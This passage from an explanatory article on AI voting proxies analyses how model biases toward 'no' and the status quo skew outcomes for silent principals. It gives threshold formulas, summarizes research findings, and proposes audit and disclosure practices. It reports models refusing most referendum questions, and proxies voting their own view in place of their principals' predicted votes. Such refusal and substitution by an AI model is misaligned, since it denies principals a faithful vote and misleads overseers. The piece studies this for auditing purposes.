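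The auditor also needs to vary the wording. If "no" always keeps the existing policy, a model that tends to answer no will appear to favour the status quo. The auditor can separate the two tendencies by asking both "Should the town change its limit to 20?" and "Should the town keep its limit at 30?" The order and labels of the options also matter. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

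Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, show that changing one sentence in a prompt can greatly change how often a model chooses the default. In one of their games, seven models each chose how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a resource shared by four players. A number was already filled in, but the models were free to change it. Filling in a number raised the probability of choosing it by 42 to 70 percentage points on average, depending on the sentence that introduced it. The effect was smallest when the sentence told the model to choose whatever number it preferred. With 26 filled in, GPT-5.4's probability of choosing 26 was 27% with one sentence and 88% with another, although both said it could choose a different number.

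The effect was weaker when the models had only three options, so it might be weaker still in a yes-or-no vote. An auditor should test with the operator's real instructions and several versions of them, because a proxy that passes with one prompt may fail after a small edit.

Some of the lean may also be an accurate imitation of people. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment by Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which 486 students showed a strong bias towards the status quo. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that GPT models reproduced this kind of bias when told to act like humans, and exaggerated it when told to act with biases. Giving both versions of the questions to a group of people would show how much more a proxy leans than they do.

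### The effect of a partial lean

A hidden default probably won't be complete. Let $d$ be the fraction of silent principals' proxies that choose the existing policy, while the rest choose change. Here $u$ includes every vote cast for a silent principal, even if the operator calls it inferred. Change then gets $p(1-u)$ votes from the people who spoke and $(1-d)u$ from the proxies of those who didn't, so under a simple majority rule it needs:

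$$p(1-u) + (1-d)u > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Solving for $p$ gives:

$$p > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - (1-d)u}{1-u}$$

The table uses a silent share of 30%, as in the example.

| Silent principals' proxies choosing the existing policy ($d$) | Expressed support must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37.1% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 62.9% |
| 100% | 71.4% |

When $d$ is 50%, the requirement is the same as under abstention. In the example, 250 of the 300 proxies chose the existing policy, so $d$ is 83.3% and the requirement is 64.3%, which is more than the 60% support the change had.

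A quicker check is to multiply the number of silent principals by $2d-1$, where $d$ is the share of them whose proxies vote for the status quo. For change to pass, supporters who spoke must outnumber opponents who spoke by more than the result. With 300 silent principals and $d$ at 80%, they need a lead of more than 180. If $u$ is the share of all votes that come from silent principals, change can't pass once $du$ reaches one half. With $d$ at 80%, that happens when $u$ reaches 62.5%.

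An average value of $d$ can hide large differences between votes. Suppose the model gives every empty profile the same answer on any given question, and that answer is the existing policy on half of all questions. The average is 50%, but on each question all 300 silent votes go the same way. Change then needs 71.4% of expressed votes if the silent votes back the existing policy, and 28.6% if they back change. The auditor should therefore report $d$ for the particular vote as well as the average.

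### Leans that researchers have found

The closest evidence on policy votes comes from *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. In the main test, which used short official summaries in German, one model refused almost every question. Six others voted yes on roughly half of the proposals, but Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 and Mistral Large on 8. Whether a proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference to Grok's votes, since it voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones.

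Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change. That may be right, but voting no always meant keeping the existing policy, so the experiment can't distinguish aversion to change from a habit of answering no. The lean toward no also varied with the information provided and the language used. Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25% when it received the full booklet with arguments from both sides. Mistral's share was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting those refusals as no votes would lower its Romansh share to about 48%.

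The models were giving their own answers, not representing anyone. If 30% of principals were silent, using Grok's answers as their votes would have raised the support needed among the other principals to 71.4% on 45 of the 48 proposals and lowered it to 28.6% on the other three.

Using models from several companies might not solve the problem. On a separate political questionnaire, Barmettler found that 19 models from different families averaged 92.3% agreement with one another, on a score based on how far apart their answers were. Swiss politicians from the same party scored 88.6%.

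Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found both a preference for inaction and a separate preference for the word "no". They compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. The models also answered "no" more often even when the situation was logically the same, which people didn't do.

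Chatbot training may cause both biases. In a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1, the version trained as a chatbot showed both strongly, while the version without that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. If training is the cause, a company could introduce a bias into its proxies just by updating the model.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) used a design very similar to the swapped-description test. In one of their 218 scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend could end its suffering. The friend waits for permission in one version and will go ahead unless stopped in the other, so doing nothing has opposite results. Eight models chose inaction in both versions 6% to 55% of the time. Five more did so 6% to 25% of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18%.

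Adding half of the consistent answers to the share of inaction in both versions converts these results into $d$, as in the example of 100 pairs. Gemma 3 12B, the most biased model, had a $d$ of 77%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 59%. If the same figures applied to policy votes with a silent share of 30%, the average requirement would be about 62% with Gemma and 54% with Claude. The real effect could be smaller, because Lee and colleagues selected difficult scenarios. On average, the eight models chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time in those scenarios and about 12% of the time in a sample of the ones left out. Inaction also doesn't always keep the existing policy in place, as the example of an expiring law shows.

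Asking the models to reason step by step helped somewhat. It cut the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of choosing action in both from 6% to 14%. Asking them to imagine the reversed situation before answering raised the rate of inaction in both to 57%. An auditor therefore has to run both versions separately instead of telling the proxy to consider the other one.

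*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated voting proxies for a lean toward the model's own view rather than toward the status quo. The study had four models vote on US policies for 100 fictional voters, with each proposal also reworded so that yes meant the opposite. It compared these votes with the vote each model gave when it had no voter profile. On contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its no-profile vote 57% of the time when it predicted how the voters would vote, and 72% when it judged what was in their long-term interest. For GPT-4o, the match rose from 63% to 83%.

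That is a reason to check whether a proxy has been told to predict its principal's vote or to decide what would be good for that person. But rewording a proposal doesn't change which policy already exists, and the fictional voters had detailed biographies. None of these studies tested whether voting proxies with empty profiles favour the existing policy, so the size of the lean in real proxy systems is unknown.

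### What to publish with the result

A group can make the effect of defaults visible by publishing a few extra numbers with each result. For the vote in the example, they would be:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Expressed support | 60% (420 of 700) |
| Inferred votes | 50 for, 70 against |
| Default votes | 180, all for the existing policy |
| Required support | more than 64.3% (at least 451 of 700) |
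| Official result | fails, 470–530 |
| Result without defaults | passes, 470–350 |
| Did the defaults decide the outcome? | yes |

The calculation of required support treats the inferred votes as fixed. Without the 180 defaults, the required support would have been 51.4%, so they added about 13 percentage points. If votes carry different weights, the group should publish the weight behind each figure as well as the number of people.

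The operator should also publish the results of the swapped-description test, with the model version, instructions and date, and repeat the test whenever the model version or instructions change. Labels on individual votes should stay private because they would show who had given instructions.

Each principal should be able to see the label on their own vote and correct it before the count. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* tested AI recommendations on 35 shareholder proposals and found that small changes to the instructions noticeably shifted how often the AI agreed with a leading advisory firm. It recommends alerting users when a small change in a proposal's wording would flip the AI's recommendation. A proxy could send a similar alert when its vote depends on which option it treats as the existing policy.
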